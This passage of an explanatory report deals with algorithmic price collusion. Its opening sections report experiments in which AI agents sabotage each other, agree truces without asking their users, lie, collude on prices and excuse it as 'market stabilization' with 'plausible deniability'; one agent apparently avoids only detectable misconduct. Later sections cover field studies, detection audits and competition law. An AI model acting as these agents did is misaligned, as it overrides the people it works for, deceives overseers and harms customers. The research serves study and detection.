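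Agents can also make a deal at the expense of the people they work for. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Only one could succeed, and they began sabotaging each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 episodes ended in a truce. In several, the agents agreed to a contest to see which language performed best. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

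A truce is clearly better than sabotage, and in many episodes the agents also asked a human to step in. But the two losing agents agreed to the truce without asking their users. They exceeded their role, as a lawyer does when she settles a case without asking her client, even if the settlement is sensible.

### What makes an agent collude?

The instruction to make money gives every agent a reason to consider a pact, but it doesn't explain why some refuse. Andon Labs told Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, according to BusinessDay. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 were also playing for money, yet GPT-5.5 refused every offer and Opus 5.5 rejected the idea thirty times.

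A clear prohibition might still make a large difference. TechRepublic mentions the Manager Coercion Benchmark, an experiment on AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour. Coercion is not collusion, but researchers could easily make the same comparison in the Arena by running identical games with and without a sentence that forbids agreements on price.

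Weak enforcement probably also mattered. Every complaint to management in the July games got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. TechRepublic reports that in one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a pact as risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs concludes that it feared the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

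If that is right, a referee who acted on complaints would have deterred Opus 4.8. But such a model might learn to avoid being caught. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs suggests, while calling this speculative, that Fable 5 chose which acts to refuse based on how easily others could detect them rather than how much harm they did. Fable 5 may also have learned a firmer rule about insurance fraud than about prices.

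The agents often knew that they were in a simulation, which may have made them less careful. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. If that reasoning is right, a pact in Arena is like a broken alliance in Diplomacy, and no real customer overpays. But Fable 5 also wrote that price fixing was wrong "even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered fixing prices with a rival. Awareness of the simulation can also restrain a model. Opus 4.8, for example, wondered what punishments the designers had programmed. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks the results are relevant despite the artificial setting. In remarks reported by Inc. Russia, he argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that models can.

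The test setting clearly affects how deceptive a model appears. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported days before the July results appeared that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic used its own audits and Andon Labs used a year of competition for money. Andon Labs also designed all the Arena games and decided what counted as a cartel or a lie, so an independent replication would be more useful than a few more games from the same company.

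The instructions and the referee were much the same throughout, so training better explains the differences between models. Andon Labs believes that models misbehave if their training rewarded them for it. Among the Claude models, collusion didn't rise or fall steadily with each release. Sonnet 4.5 rejected it, Opus 4.6 organised it, Opus 4.8 did less of it, Fable 5 did more, Opus 5 colluded in every game and Opus 5.5 in none. Greater ability alone doesn't explain this pattern, since the newest models would then have colluded the most. Differences in training, which developers can change, fit it better, although the changing line-up of rivals may account for part of it.

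### Calling it something else

Andon Labs was most struck by how Fable 5 justified itself. It first ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal. Later in the same run, when rivals were undercutting it by pennies, it considered proposing a pact and reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 did something similar in July. It recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination, TechRepublic reports.

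Andon Labs interprets this as the behaviour of models that want the reward for misconduct but don't want to think of themselves as bad. Other readings are possible, since written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what causes an action. Researchers could test this interpretation the way Fish and colleagues tested their agents' plans, by deleting the excuse from an agent's reasoning and checking whether it still proposes the pact. If it does, the agent didn't need the excuse to propose it.

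The passages are better evidence of what the models knew. It is usually hard to show that a program knows it is breaking a rule, but here the agent wrote it down. However, agents in these simulations produce far more text than they can process at once, so they regularly compress their records. Fable 5 may have lost the passage in which it ruled out price fixing by the time it thought of market stabilisation. But it also twice described a proposal as "technically collusion" while deciding what to do, noted how much it could earn, and went ahead both times.

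## Has algorithmic pricing raised real prices, and how could anyone tell?

Economists who study real markets can't calculate the competitive price as an experimenter can, so they have to use other evidence to work out why a price is high. Suppose two sellers keep their price at $2.50 for a year, install pricing software, and charge $3 a year later. They may be colluding, but their costs may have risen or buyers may want the product more. The software may also be better than a manager at forecasting when buyers will pay more.

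*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes two further obstacles. Firms rarely announce that they use pricing software, so researchers don't know which prices it set. Firms that adopt it may also differ from firms that don't. For example, an ambitious manager might buy the software and also find other ways to raise margins, in which case margins would have risen without the software.

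### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany has unusually good data on petrol prices. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which shares the prices with websites, phone apps and navigation systems. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study pricing software that became widely available to stations in 2017. An earlier version of the paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) covers every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. Both versions use margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) so that higher oil prices aren't mistaken for weaker competition.

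Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from their pricing behaviour. According to Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, the team tracked four things at each station: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

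The timing supports the method, but it is still a guess whether any given station adopted algorithmic pricing. The 2021 version used three signs of adoption instead of four and counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters.

To separate the software's effect from that of an ambitious manager, the researchers looked at the station's brand. A brand's headquarters may train its stations to use new software or help pay for it, which makes a station more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to its own manager or street. The researchers couldn't observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy. With this method, they found that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. The method would mislead if a brand that introduced the software also told its stations to price less aggressively.

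The most informative results come from small markets. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting algorithmic pricing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Clark and Ershov estimate the rise at almost 40 per cent, while the Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2024) gives 30 per cent in its announcement of a talk by Ershov. In the 2021 version, which covered only two-station markets, the rise was 3.2 cents a litre, or about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

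The software seems to have changed how stations dealt with each other, since better forecasting can't easily explain this pattern. A station that forecasts demand well should earn more whether or not it has a rival, and whether or not that rival also has the software. But a station alone in its market gained nothing from adopting the software, and neither did a market where only one of two stations adopted it.

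The 2021 version adds that margins didn't begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. Once both had adopted it, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Such matching would make undercutting unprofitable, and one would expect the delay if the programs had to learn this.

Even so, the German margins could have risen without collusion in the usual sense. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a model that fast pricing technology can raise prices by itself, because a firm that always reacts quickly gives its rivals less reason to cut their prices. In the model, prices can reach collusive levels without traditional collusive strategies if every firm has the technology, and they can also rise if only one firm has it. The German data fit the first prediction well,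 although simple fast matching should have raised margins soon after adoption, not a year later. The data don't support the second prediction, because margins did not change when only one of two stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

Another possibility is that rival stations bought the same pricing software. Harrington (2024) says that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Two copies of one program might raise prices because they respond to market conditions in the same way, or because the supplier uses data from both clients. The price records don't show which product a station used, so the study can't separate these cases from programs that learned independently to avoid price wars. For this reason, Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour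 by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

Another petrol study, *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023), examined a market in which firms had shared detailed, frequent data on each other's prices. Margins rose after an antitrust case was settled and one firm lost access to the data. Byrne and colleagues argue that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't react to them quickly, which commits it to its own price. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one language model had no access to its rival's past prices. Losing information can therefore raise or lower prices, and a rise in margins after such a loss doesn't show that firms reached an agreement.

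### Sellers on online marketplaces

Many online merchants use repricing tools, which automatically change a product's price when a competitor changes its own. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) compared prices before and after merchants began to use one. At first, the merchants cut their prices by 16.93 per cent, and market prices fell by 9.67 per cent.

A merchant whose tool always undercuts will soon face a competitor whose tool does the same, and both will end up with almost no profit. In response, the companies that sell the tools developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. If they do, the tools undercut each other again from the higher price, and the cycle repeats. Klein's Q-learning programs developed similar cycles in simulation, but people designed the price increases in the resetting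 strategies.

When a merchant adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. The two estimates come from different events, but combining them gives a sense of scale. A product that cost $100 before repricing would cost $90.33 after the first change and $100.63 after the second, so the increase would cancel the buyers' entire gain. The tools would therefore appear to help buyers if an economist measured prices soon after merchants adopted them, but to hurt buyers if the measurements began just before the resets.

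Musolff's estimate of how resetting affects prices is fairly convincing. A shortage could also make every merchant raise prices at about the same time, but it wouldn't naturally recur on the schedule of a merchant's software. Whether resetting is collusion is a separate question. A merchant could say she is just experimenting when she raises her price, sees whether anyone follows, and lowers it again if nobody does. She has exchanged no messages and made no promises, and any shopkeeper may try a higher price. But the strategy is meant to lead rivals to a higher price, a purpose that can't be shown for most learning programs. It rewards rivals for following, though it doesn't clearly punish those that don't.

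Musolff's model implies that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that prices could rise significantly if the available tools stay the same. But such cycles are fairly rare so far, even among products with at least one merchant who uses a repricing tool.

In the thesis paper *Algorithms in the Wild*, Bramante tested commercial repricers by running a purpose-built repricing program on an online marketplace. Controlling one seller let Bramante decide when its price changed, which researchers in most field studies cannot do. The commercial tools were often less sophisticated than expected, and even simple ones could behave collusively under certain market conditions. If these results are typical, regulators who look only for advanced AI will miss some collusive pricing.

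Coordination between programs may also lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) combines simulations with data from Amazon to study sellers that choose both a price and an advertising budget. Learning algorithms can settle on prices below the competitive level if shoppers find it hard to search. Sellers that stop outbidding each other for advertisements have lower costs, so they can charge less, which benefits buyers.

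There is much less real-world evidence on language models. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) cited only the petrol study and Musolff's as real-world evidence that supports concern about algorithmic collusion, and it found no overall consensus among researchers. Its evidence on language models came from simulations. Bichler and colleagues mention that software vendors now offer designs for merchant agents that can prepare a price change for a person to approve. Early field data may therefore come from shops where the model proposed the price and a person accepted it, which would make it harder to tell which of them was responsible for an increase.

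### Apartment rents

Rents are the clearest example of the problem of a shared supplier. In more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs claimed that RealPage's software had let American apartment owners coordinate on higher rents. The owners wouldn't have needed to contact each other, because their information could pass through the software.

The obvious defence of pricing software is that it forecasts demand better. A landlord without good data may charge too little when demand is strong and leave flats empty when it is weak. Software that corrects both mistakes would raise rents in a boom and lower them in a slump. If rents went up in the boom and stayed up in the slump while flats stood empty, coordination would be a better explanation. Rents would rise in a boom under either explanation, so data from a boom alone can't distinguish them.

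A second approach is to test whether landlords set rents to maximize their own profit or the combined profit of everyone using the same software. Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at $1,500 a month. If she raises the rent by $50, five tenants will leave and their flats will stay empty. She gains 95 × $50 = $4,750 and loses 5 × $1,500 = $7,500, so the increase leaves her $2,750 a month worse off. Now suppose three of the five tenants move into empty flats owned by other clients of the software, also at $1,500. Those owners gain $4,500, so the clients as a group are $1,750 better off. A landlord who raises the rent anyway is behaving as if the other owners' profit were her own.

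An economist who can estimate where tenants go when rents rise can check which of the two calculations fits the rents landlords charge. A small error in that estimate can reverse the conclusion. If three tenants would leave instead of five, the landlord gains $4,850 and loses $4,500, so the same increase would be profitable without collusion.

### Testing the price and testing the reaction

The field studies infer collusion from patterns across many markets. A regulator usually wants to know whether particular sellers are colluding. Several proposed tests address that question, but each misses some cases.

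The most direct test is to compare the price with a competitive benchmark, as the profit-gain index does. Even in a laboratory it is easy to choose the wrong benchmark, as Keppo and colleagues did for their markets with more than two sellers. For a real market, the regulator has to estimate costs and demand first. The test would also give a false positive for a firm that has no rivals because it invented the product, and for two sellers whose programs had never learned to undercut each other. It would miss a cartel that has lasted so long that everyone takes its price as normal.

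A regulator could instead force one program to cut its price and watch whether the other retaliates, as Calvano and colleagues did in simulation. This requires no estimate of the competitive price. But a price cut in response doesn't prove collusion, because sellers in fierce competition also match their rivals' cuts, and the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested usually cut their prices even after a rival had raised its own. The test also misses sellers that keep prices high without threatening to retaliate.

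Pricing software is also hard to test outside its market. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a pricing program takes in so much data that nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. And a firm could hide collusive behaviour from the testers, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

### The no-regret audit

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses records from the pricing program's actual use and requires neither its code nor its rivals' records. In each round, the program assigns a probability to every possible price and then draws one at random. The seller has to record those probabilities, the price drawn and the quantity sold. The regulator also needs a range that contains the seller's cost per unit.

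The audit takes each price the seller used and asks how much more it would have earned by replacing that price, every time, with the best alternative. The answer is called calibrated regret. If σ is a rule that replaces each price p with some price σ(p), x(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at p in that round, and c is its cost, then

regret = the largest average, over all rules σ, of (σ(p) − c) × x(σ(p)) − (p − c) × x(p).

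The regulator doesn't know the seller's cost c, so it calculates the regret for every cost in the range and keeps the lowest result, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.

The records show what the seller sold at the price it posted, but not what it would have sold at other prices. The audit estimates those missing sales by dividing the sales at each posted price by the probability of posting it. If a program posts $2.50 in one round out of ten, each sale at $2.50 counts ten times, to make up for the nine rounds at other prices. Over many rounds, this gives the right average sales at each price.

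Consider the market with 100 buyers and prices of $3 and $2.50. Seller A posts $3 with probability 0.9 and $2.50 with probability 0.1, while its rival stays at $3. A's records show average sales of 50 units at $3 and 100 at $2.50. If A had replaced $3 with $2.50, its average profit would have risen by

0.9 × [(2.50 − c) × 100 − (3 − c) × 50] = 0.9 × (100 − 50c).

At A's true cost of $1, that is $45 a round. If the regulator knows only that the cost is between $0.80 and $1.20, the lowest possible figure is $36, which assumes a cost of $1.20. If the regulator's target is a regret of $10 a round, a seller passes Hartline and colleagues' test when its estimated regret, plus a margin for error, is no more than $20, twice the target. The table leaves out the margin for error.

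| Seller A's situation | Possible cost | Lowest regret per round | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly charges $3, rival at $3 | $0.80 to $1.20 | $36.00 | Fails |
| Mostly charges $3, rival at $3 | $0.80 to $2.00 | $0 | Passes |
| Mostly charges $2.50, rival at $2.50 | $0.80 to $1.20 | $6.50 | Passes |

In the third row, A sells 50 units at $2.50 and none at $3. Its small regret comes entirely from the rounds when it tried $3.

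If A's cost were $2, as in the second row, it would earn $50 a round at either price, so nobody could blame it for choosing $3. A pass means that some cost in the range would make the seller's prices close to the best it could do, given what its rivals charged. The seller's real cost may be different. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that sellers can pass by behaving as if their costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would have led them to lower prices. They argue that regulators face the same problem with human sellers, whose minds they can't read either.

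The calculation leaves out any price war that A's cut might start, so a seller that stays at $3 for fear of retaliation fails the test. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they regard prices that depend on such threats as collusive. Hotels that all charge more on busy weekdays can still pass, because each is responding to demand that all of them can see.

### Why the audit checks every price separately

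A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, which is the standard for ordinary no-regret strategies. Hartline and colleagues give an example of a seller that would wrongly pass it. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price seller 2 charges. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, because it would have lost either the buyers with low valuations or the high margin on the others. But seller 1 would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it fails the stricter audit.

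*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simpler standard fails even when no seller has private information, because an opponent can manipulate a seller that meets the standard into charging too much. In a similar case, the randomising seller B from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* earned 0.368 a round while its rival charged just under 1. Against the rival's actual prices, B could have earned almost 1 a round by always undercutting slightly, so its regret is about 0.63 and it would fail the audit. The audit can therefore catch an arrangement that a forced price cut would miss.

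### Whom the audit would wrongly accuse

A seller can fail the audit without having colluded. Its pricing program may be poor, or its costs may have changed during the audit, which assumes constant costs. Hartline and colleagues accept that some innocent sellers will fail, but defend the standard on the grounds that good algorithms can meet it.

Even a good program fails the audit if it experiments too little. If A had charged $3 in every round, the regulator wouldn't know how many units A would have sold at $2.50. Hartline and colleagues suggest making such programs choose a price completely at random in a small share of rounds. The refined audit no longer requires that every price have some chance of being posted. Instead, it counts missing evidence against the seller by assuming the highest regret consistent with the records. With 100 buyers, A might have sold as many as 100 units at $2.50,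 so its regret could be as high as $50 if each unit costs $1.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. In the original audit, if the smallest probability of any price stays the same throughout, the margin for error is

k × P × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k² / α) / T),

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the most a seller could take in a round, π is that smallest probability, α is the accepted risk of a wrong result, and T is the number of rounds. In the example, k is 2, P is $300 and π is 0.1. With α at 5 per cent, the margin is about $21,000 divided by the square root of T. It falls to $20 only after 1.1 million rounds, and until then even a seller that priced perfectly would fail. If prices changed every five minutes, that would take more than ten years.

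Den Boer and colleagues raised this objection against Q-learning, and it also applies to the regulator. The formula is conservative, and Hartline and colleagues hope that later tests will need less data. For now, the audit suits software that changes prices every few seconds much better than it suits an ordinary shop.

### Finding partners at a card table

Online poker sites face a similar task when two players secretly work together. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling developed a method for detecting colluding players by measuring how much each one's choices raise the other's winnings, which doesn't require intercepting their messages.

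In this invented example with three players, each row shows how one player's choices change everyone's expected winnings over 100 hands, compared with ordinary play. Each row adds up to zero because the players can win money only from each other.

| | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben | Effect on Cem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's choices | −$2 | +$9 | −$7 |
| Ben's choices | +$8 | −$1 | −$7 |
| Cem's choices | −$3 | −$3 | +$6 |
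| Total | +$3 | +$5 | −$8 |

Ann and Ben each make choices that cost them a little and help the other a lot, and Cem loses even though he plays well for himself. The totals still look harmless because Ann and Ben have won only a few dollars.

To fill in such a table, the investigator must estimate what each position is worth and have enough hands for luck to average out. Partners who seldom sit at the same table, or who help each other only in a few large pots, could escape notice. The investigator could also wrongly accuse two cautious players who avoid betting against each other out of habit. A weak player whose mistakes happen to benefit one opponent is easier to clear, because the help goes in only one direction.

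In a market, helping a rival is much weaker evidence of collusion, because whenever a seller raises its price for any reason, some of its customers go to its rivals. A seller looks suspicious when it gives up its own profit to help a rival, as Ann did with her −$2. When A charges $3 against a rival at $3, it gives up $50 that it could have earned in that round by undercutting, and leaves its rival with $100 instead of nothing. The no-regret audit measures the $50, and the poker method measures the $100. A regulator with access to both sellers' records could check whether each was making such sacrifices for the other, which would be harder to blame on one bad program.

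### Reading what a model writes

*Faithful yet Collusive*, which covers nine language models, found that a model's written reasoning about its prices is not enough on its own to detect collusion, even though it seems to be an easier kind of evidence.

Bichler and colleagues advise auditors to examine the whole set-up, including what the agent is shown, because inspecting the model and its instructions isn't enough either. The records for a no-regret audit are easiest to get from an agent that assigns a probability to each price, as some agents in their study did. The agents that kept prices high named a single price each round, so there were no probabilities to check.

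## What does competition law forbid when software sets the price?

Competition law generally lets a firm charge a high price and react to a rival's prices, but forbids it from agreeing on prices with that rival. A regulator could therefore prove that two sellers hold their price at $3 by punishing each other's price cuts and still have no case. A court has to decide whether the two pricing programs, or the firms that use them, have made an agreement.

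### Why the offence is the agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Harrington explains that courts have in effect replaced that list with the word "agreement". In 1946 the Supreme Court described an agreement as a "meeting of minds", and in 1984 as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, so a court doesn't ask whether the price was reasonable.

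A firm may legally watch a rival and respond to what it does, even if both firms understand what they are doing. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. In 2002, Judge Richard Posner thought the Sherman Act was broad enough to treat a price increase as an offer that rivals accept by raising their own prices. He later changed his mind, and wrote in 2015 that a firm may raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise" and fearing the consequences if they don't.

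One reason for the rule is that a court would have no sensible order to give if it convicted the two sellers for staying at $3 without communicating. As the legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962, the court couldn't tell seller A to ignore B's prices, because a seller that ignores its rivals can't compete with them. The court could order both to charge $2.50, but then it would have to work out the competitive price and revise it whenever costs changed, as the regulator of a water company does. An order not to discuss prices is much easier to obey and enforce.

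Harrington gives another reason, the risk of convicting innocent firms. If one petrol station follows every price rise at another, the two may be colluding, or both may be paying more for fuel. The difference lies in what the managers are thinking, and evidence that they communicated gives a court some idea of that. Courts do without direct evidence of communication only when communication is almost the only possible explanation, as when firms submit identical secret bids for a made-to-order item that nobody has sold before.

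The legal scholar Louis Kaplow has pointed out that this is odd. Firms face heavy penalties for talk that helps them coordinate, but they may coordinate freely if they do so without talking. This gap matters more if programs need less talk than people do to coordinate.

### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices". The EU Court of Justice says firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without an agreement. For example, a firm might tell a rival what it plans to charge, and the rival might take this into account without promising anything. The Court still allows every firm to adapt intelligently to its rivals' behaviour. Parallel prices alone prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them, so European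 authorities otherwise need some evidence of contact.

The contact can be slight, as the Court's *Eturas* ruling of 2016 shows. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared online booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message announcing a 3 per cent cap on online discounts, and changed the software so that larger discounts took extra steps. The Court held that a national court could presume that an agency that knew about the message had joined in, unless the agency had publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as a record of giving larger discounts. But proof that the administrator had sent the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

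### Four ways for software to coordinate prices

*Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, by the competition lawyers Ezrachi and Stucke, describes four cases that regulators still use to discuss the problem. The last column of the table summarizes how present law treats each case.

| Case | What happens | Evidence of agreement | Is it illegal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messenger | People form a cartel and software carries it out | Strong | Yes |
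| Hub and spoke | Competitors all use one supplier's algorithm | Mixed | Depends on what they agreed or shared |
| Predictable agent | Each firm separately designs software to follow price increases and punish cuts | None | Rarely |
| Autonomous machine | Each firm's software learns to coordinate while seeking profit | None | Probably not |

In the simplest case, known as the messenger case, people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged sellers of posters on Amazon who had agreed on prices and written code to keep to them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority brought a similar case in 2016 against two poster sellers who had agreed not to undercut each other. Ezrachi and Stucke note that such an agreement is illegal even if the software fails to carry it out.

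People can also reach an agreement through a computer system. In an American case from the early 1990s, the government accused airlines of negotiating through the system that told travel agents their fares. An airline would announce a higher fare with a future starting date, which cost it almost nothing because it could withdraw the fare before then. Rivals replied with their own announcements, sometimes for several weeks, until all had filed the same fare with the same starting date. In the settlement, the airlines kept the right to publish fares but gave up most uses of these starting dates. Harrington adds that some airlines punished a rival's low fare by cutting their own fares on its home routes and labelling those fares "FU".

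In a hub-and-spoke case, the software supplier is the hub and its customers are the spokes. If the customers agree with each other to follow the software's prices, they have formed a cartel. If each customer only has its own contract with the supplier, American courts normally apply the more lenient "rule of reason", under which they examine the effect on competition. Competitors can also break British law without dealing with each other directly. According to Ezrachi and Stucke, this requires that one firm disclose its future prices to a supplier, intending the supplier to pass them on, and that another firm use them knowing how the supplier got them. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a rival's confidential data, even if nobody has told the firm that it does.

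The resetting tools that some online merchants use are close to the predictable agent, since each merchant independently chooses a tool designed to draw rivals' prices up. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair conduct without proving an agreement, although Ezrachi and Stucke note that the agency lost its main cases of this kind. In *Ethyl*, one of those cases, the court required evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or of the lack of any legitimate business reason. A merchant can easily give a legitimate reason for using a repricing tool, since it saves her from checking prices by hand.

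Harrington's two booksellers are an example of the autonomous machine scenario. He concludes that they haven't broken section 1, because their managers couldn't have predicted the price rise and nobody at either firm had an understanding with anyone at the other. Ezrachi and Stucke say liability in this scenario is unclear.

They also assume that the software already has rules against price fixing, and say that without them the case would resemble the messenger. If they mean that leaving out the rules is the same as forming a cartel, they go too far, because a manager who forgot to forbid price fixing hasn't agreed to it. But the omission could be evidence of carelessness, which matters when a court asks what the firm should have foreseen.

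In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can open a market investigation and remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached any understanding. It could therefore act against predictable agents, and probably against autonomous machines too, although its remedies would correct the market rather than punish an offence.

### Las Vegas hotels and their software

American courts have mostly dealt with competitors that use the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) concerned casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used Cendyn's pricing software. It was the first decision on the issue by an American appeals court, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

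FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* gives the full opinion. The hotels had adopted the software one by one over about ten years. It recommended a price for each room at least once a day. Clients were free to reject the recommendations, but Cendyn advertised that they accepted 90 per cent of them. On appeal, the guests who sued argued only that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised room prices. They dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the software, and they didn't claim that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

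The judges ruled against the plaintiffs. They compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, whose suggestions may raise a hotel's profits without restricting competition for guests. Hotels that hired the same market researcher would likewise still want to win guests from each other. The hotels had decided separately to buy Cendyn's advice, so none could be sure that the others wouldn't undercut it if it raised its prices. An agreement to follow the advice would have given them that assurance.

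The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It objected that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny, although experts agree that such software can raise prices and make collusion easier. The judges' economic reasoning also overlooks a way that sharing an adviser could do harm. In Cao and Hu's theory of two sellers with the same adviser, matching recommendations can make undercutting look unprofitable without any agreement or exchange of confidential data. This is only a theory, and the guests hadn't shown that it described Las Vegas.

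In April 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Law360, *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*). The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore still binds federal courts in the circuit's nine western states. But the Supreme Court doesn't endorse a ruling by declining to review it, and courts elsewhere can disagree.

### RealPage and the renters

RealPage's software for landlords differed from Cendyn's in the data it used. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), it recommended rents using confidential information from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy. The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. It accused them of agreeing to share this information, and accused RealPage and its clients of agreeing to use software that they knew would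 align their rents. In a third claim, it accused RealPage of trying to monopolise the market for such software.

The government also objected to the software's "guardrails", which overrode the normal calculation in ways that tended to push rents up. Suppose, for example, that the model recommends raising a rent of $1,500 by 5 per cent and later lowering it by 5 per cent. The rent would end at about $1,496 without guardrails, but at about $1,559 if a guardrail limited each reduction to 1 per cent.

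RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, and *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge had approved it. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set them individually. A monitor will check compliance for at least three years.

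RealPage paid no financial penalty and didn't have to admit wrongdoing, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reports that a group favouring tougher enforcement criticised the settlement, and that the government told the court in spring 2026 that the settlement fully resolved the problem. The settlement addresses the exchange of confidential data, but it does much less about software that uses public data, which can still give two landlords similar advice.

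Several landlords have settled with the government too. A judge approved Greystar's agreement in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). The court had entered a final judgment covering LivCor by 1 July (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). Willow Bridge consented to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) that month. North Carolina's case was still active after the federal settlement with RealPage (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

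Renters had sued separately, and Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved their settlements in October 2026. The official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000 and notes that the defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. The RealPage settlements show what firms will pay or give up to avoid a trial. *Gibson* remains the more useful guide to how judges reason, because none of these settlements required a court to decide whether the software had broken the law.

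### California and New York

California was one of two states that adopted their own rules in October 2025. Its AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not. The law prohibits both using such a method as part of a conspiracy and coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. People who sue for conspiracy under California's antitrust law also no longer have to begin by alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. This makes it easier to start a case, but a hotel that chose its software independently and was free to ignore the recommendations would still have a good defence.

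New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rents. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that gathers information from several landlords and uses it to recommend prices. The ban applies without proof that the landlords made a separate agreement with each other. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates freedom of speech by banning even advice based on public information.

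The two laws carry different risks. California's lets landlords use the same software as long as nobody conspires or coerces, even if rents rise. New York's can apply to those landlords, but it may also stop a small landlord from getting useful advice that harms nobody.

### Two agents make a pact by email

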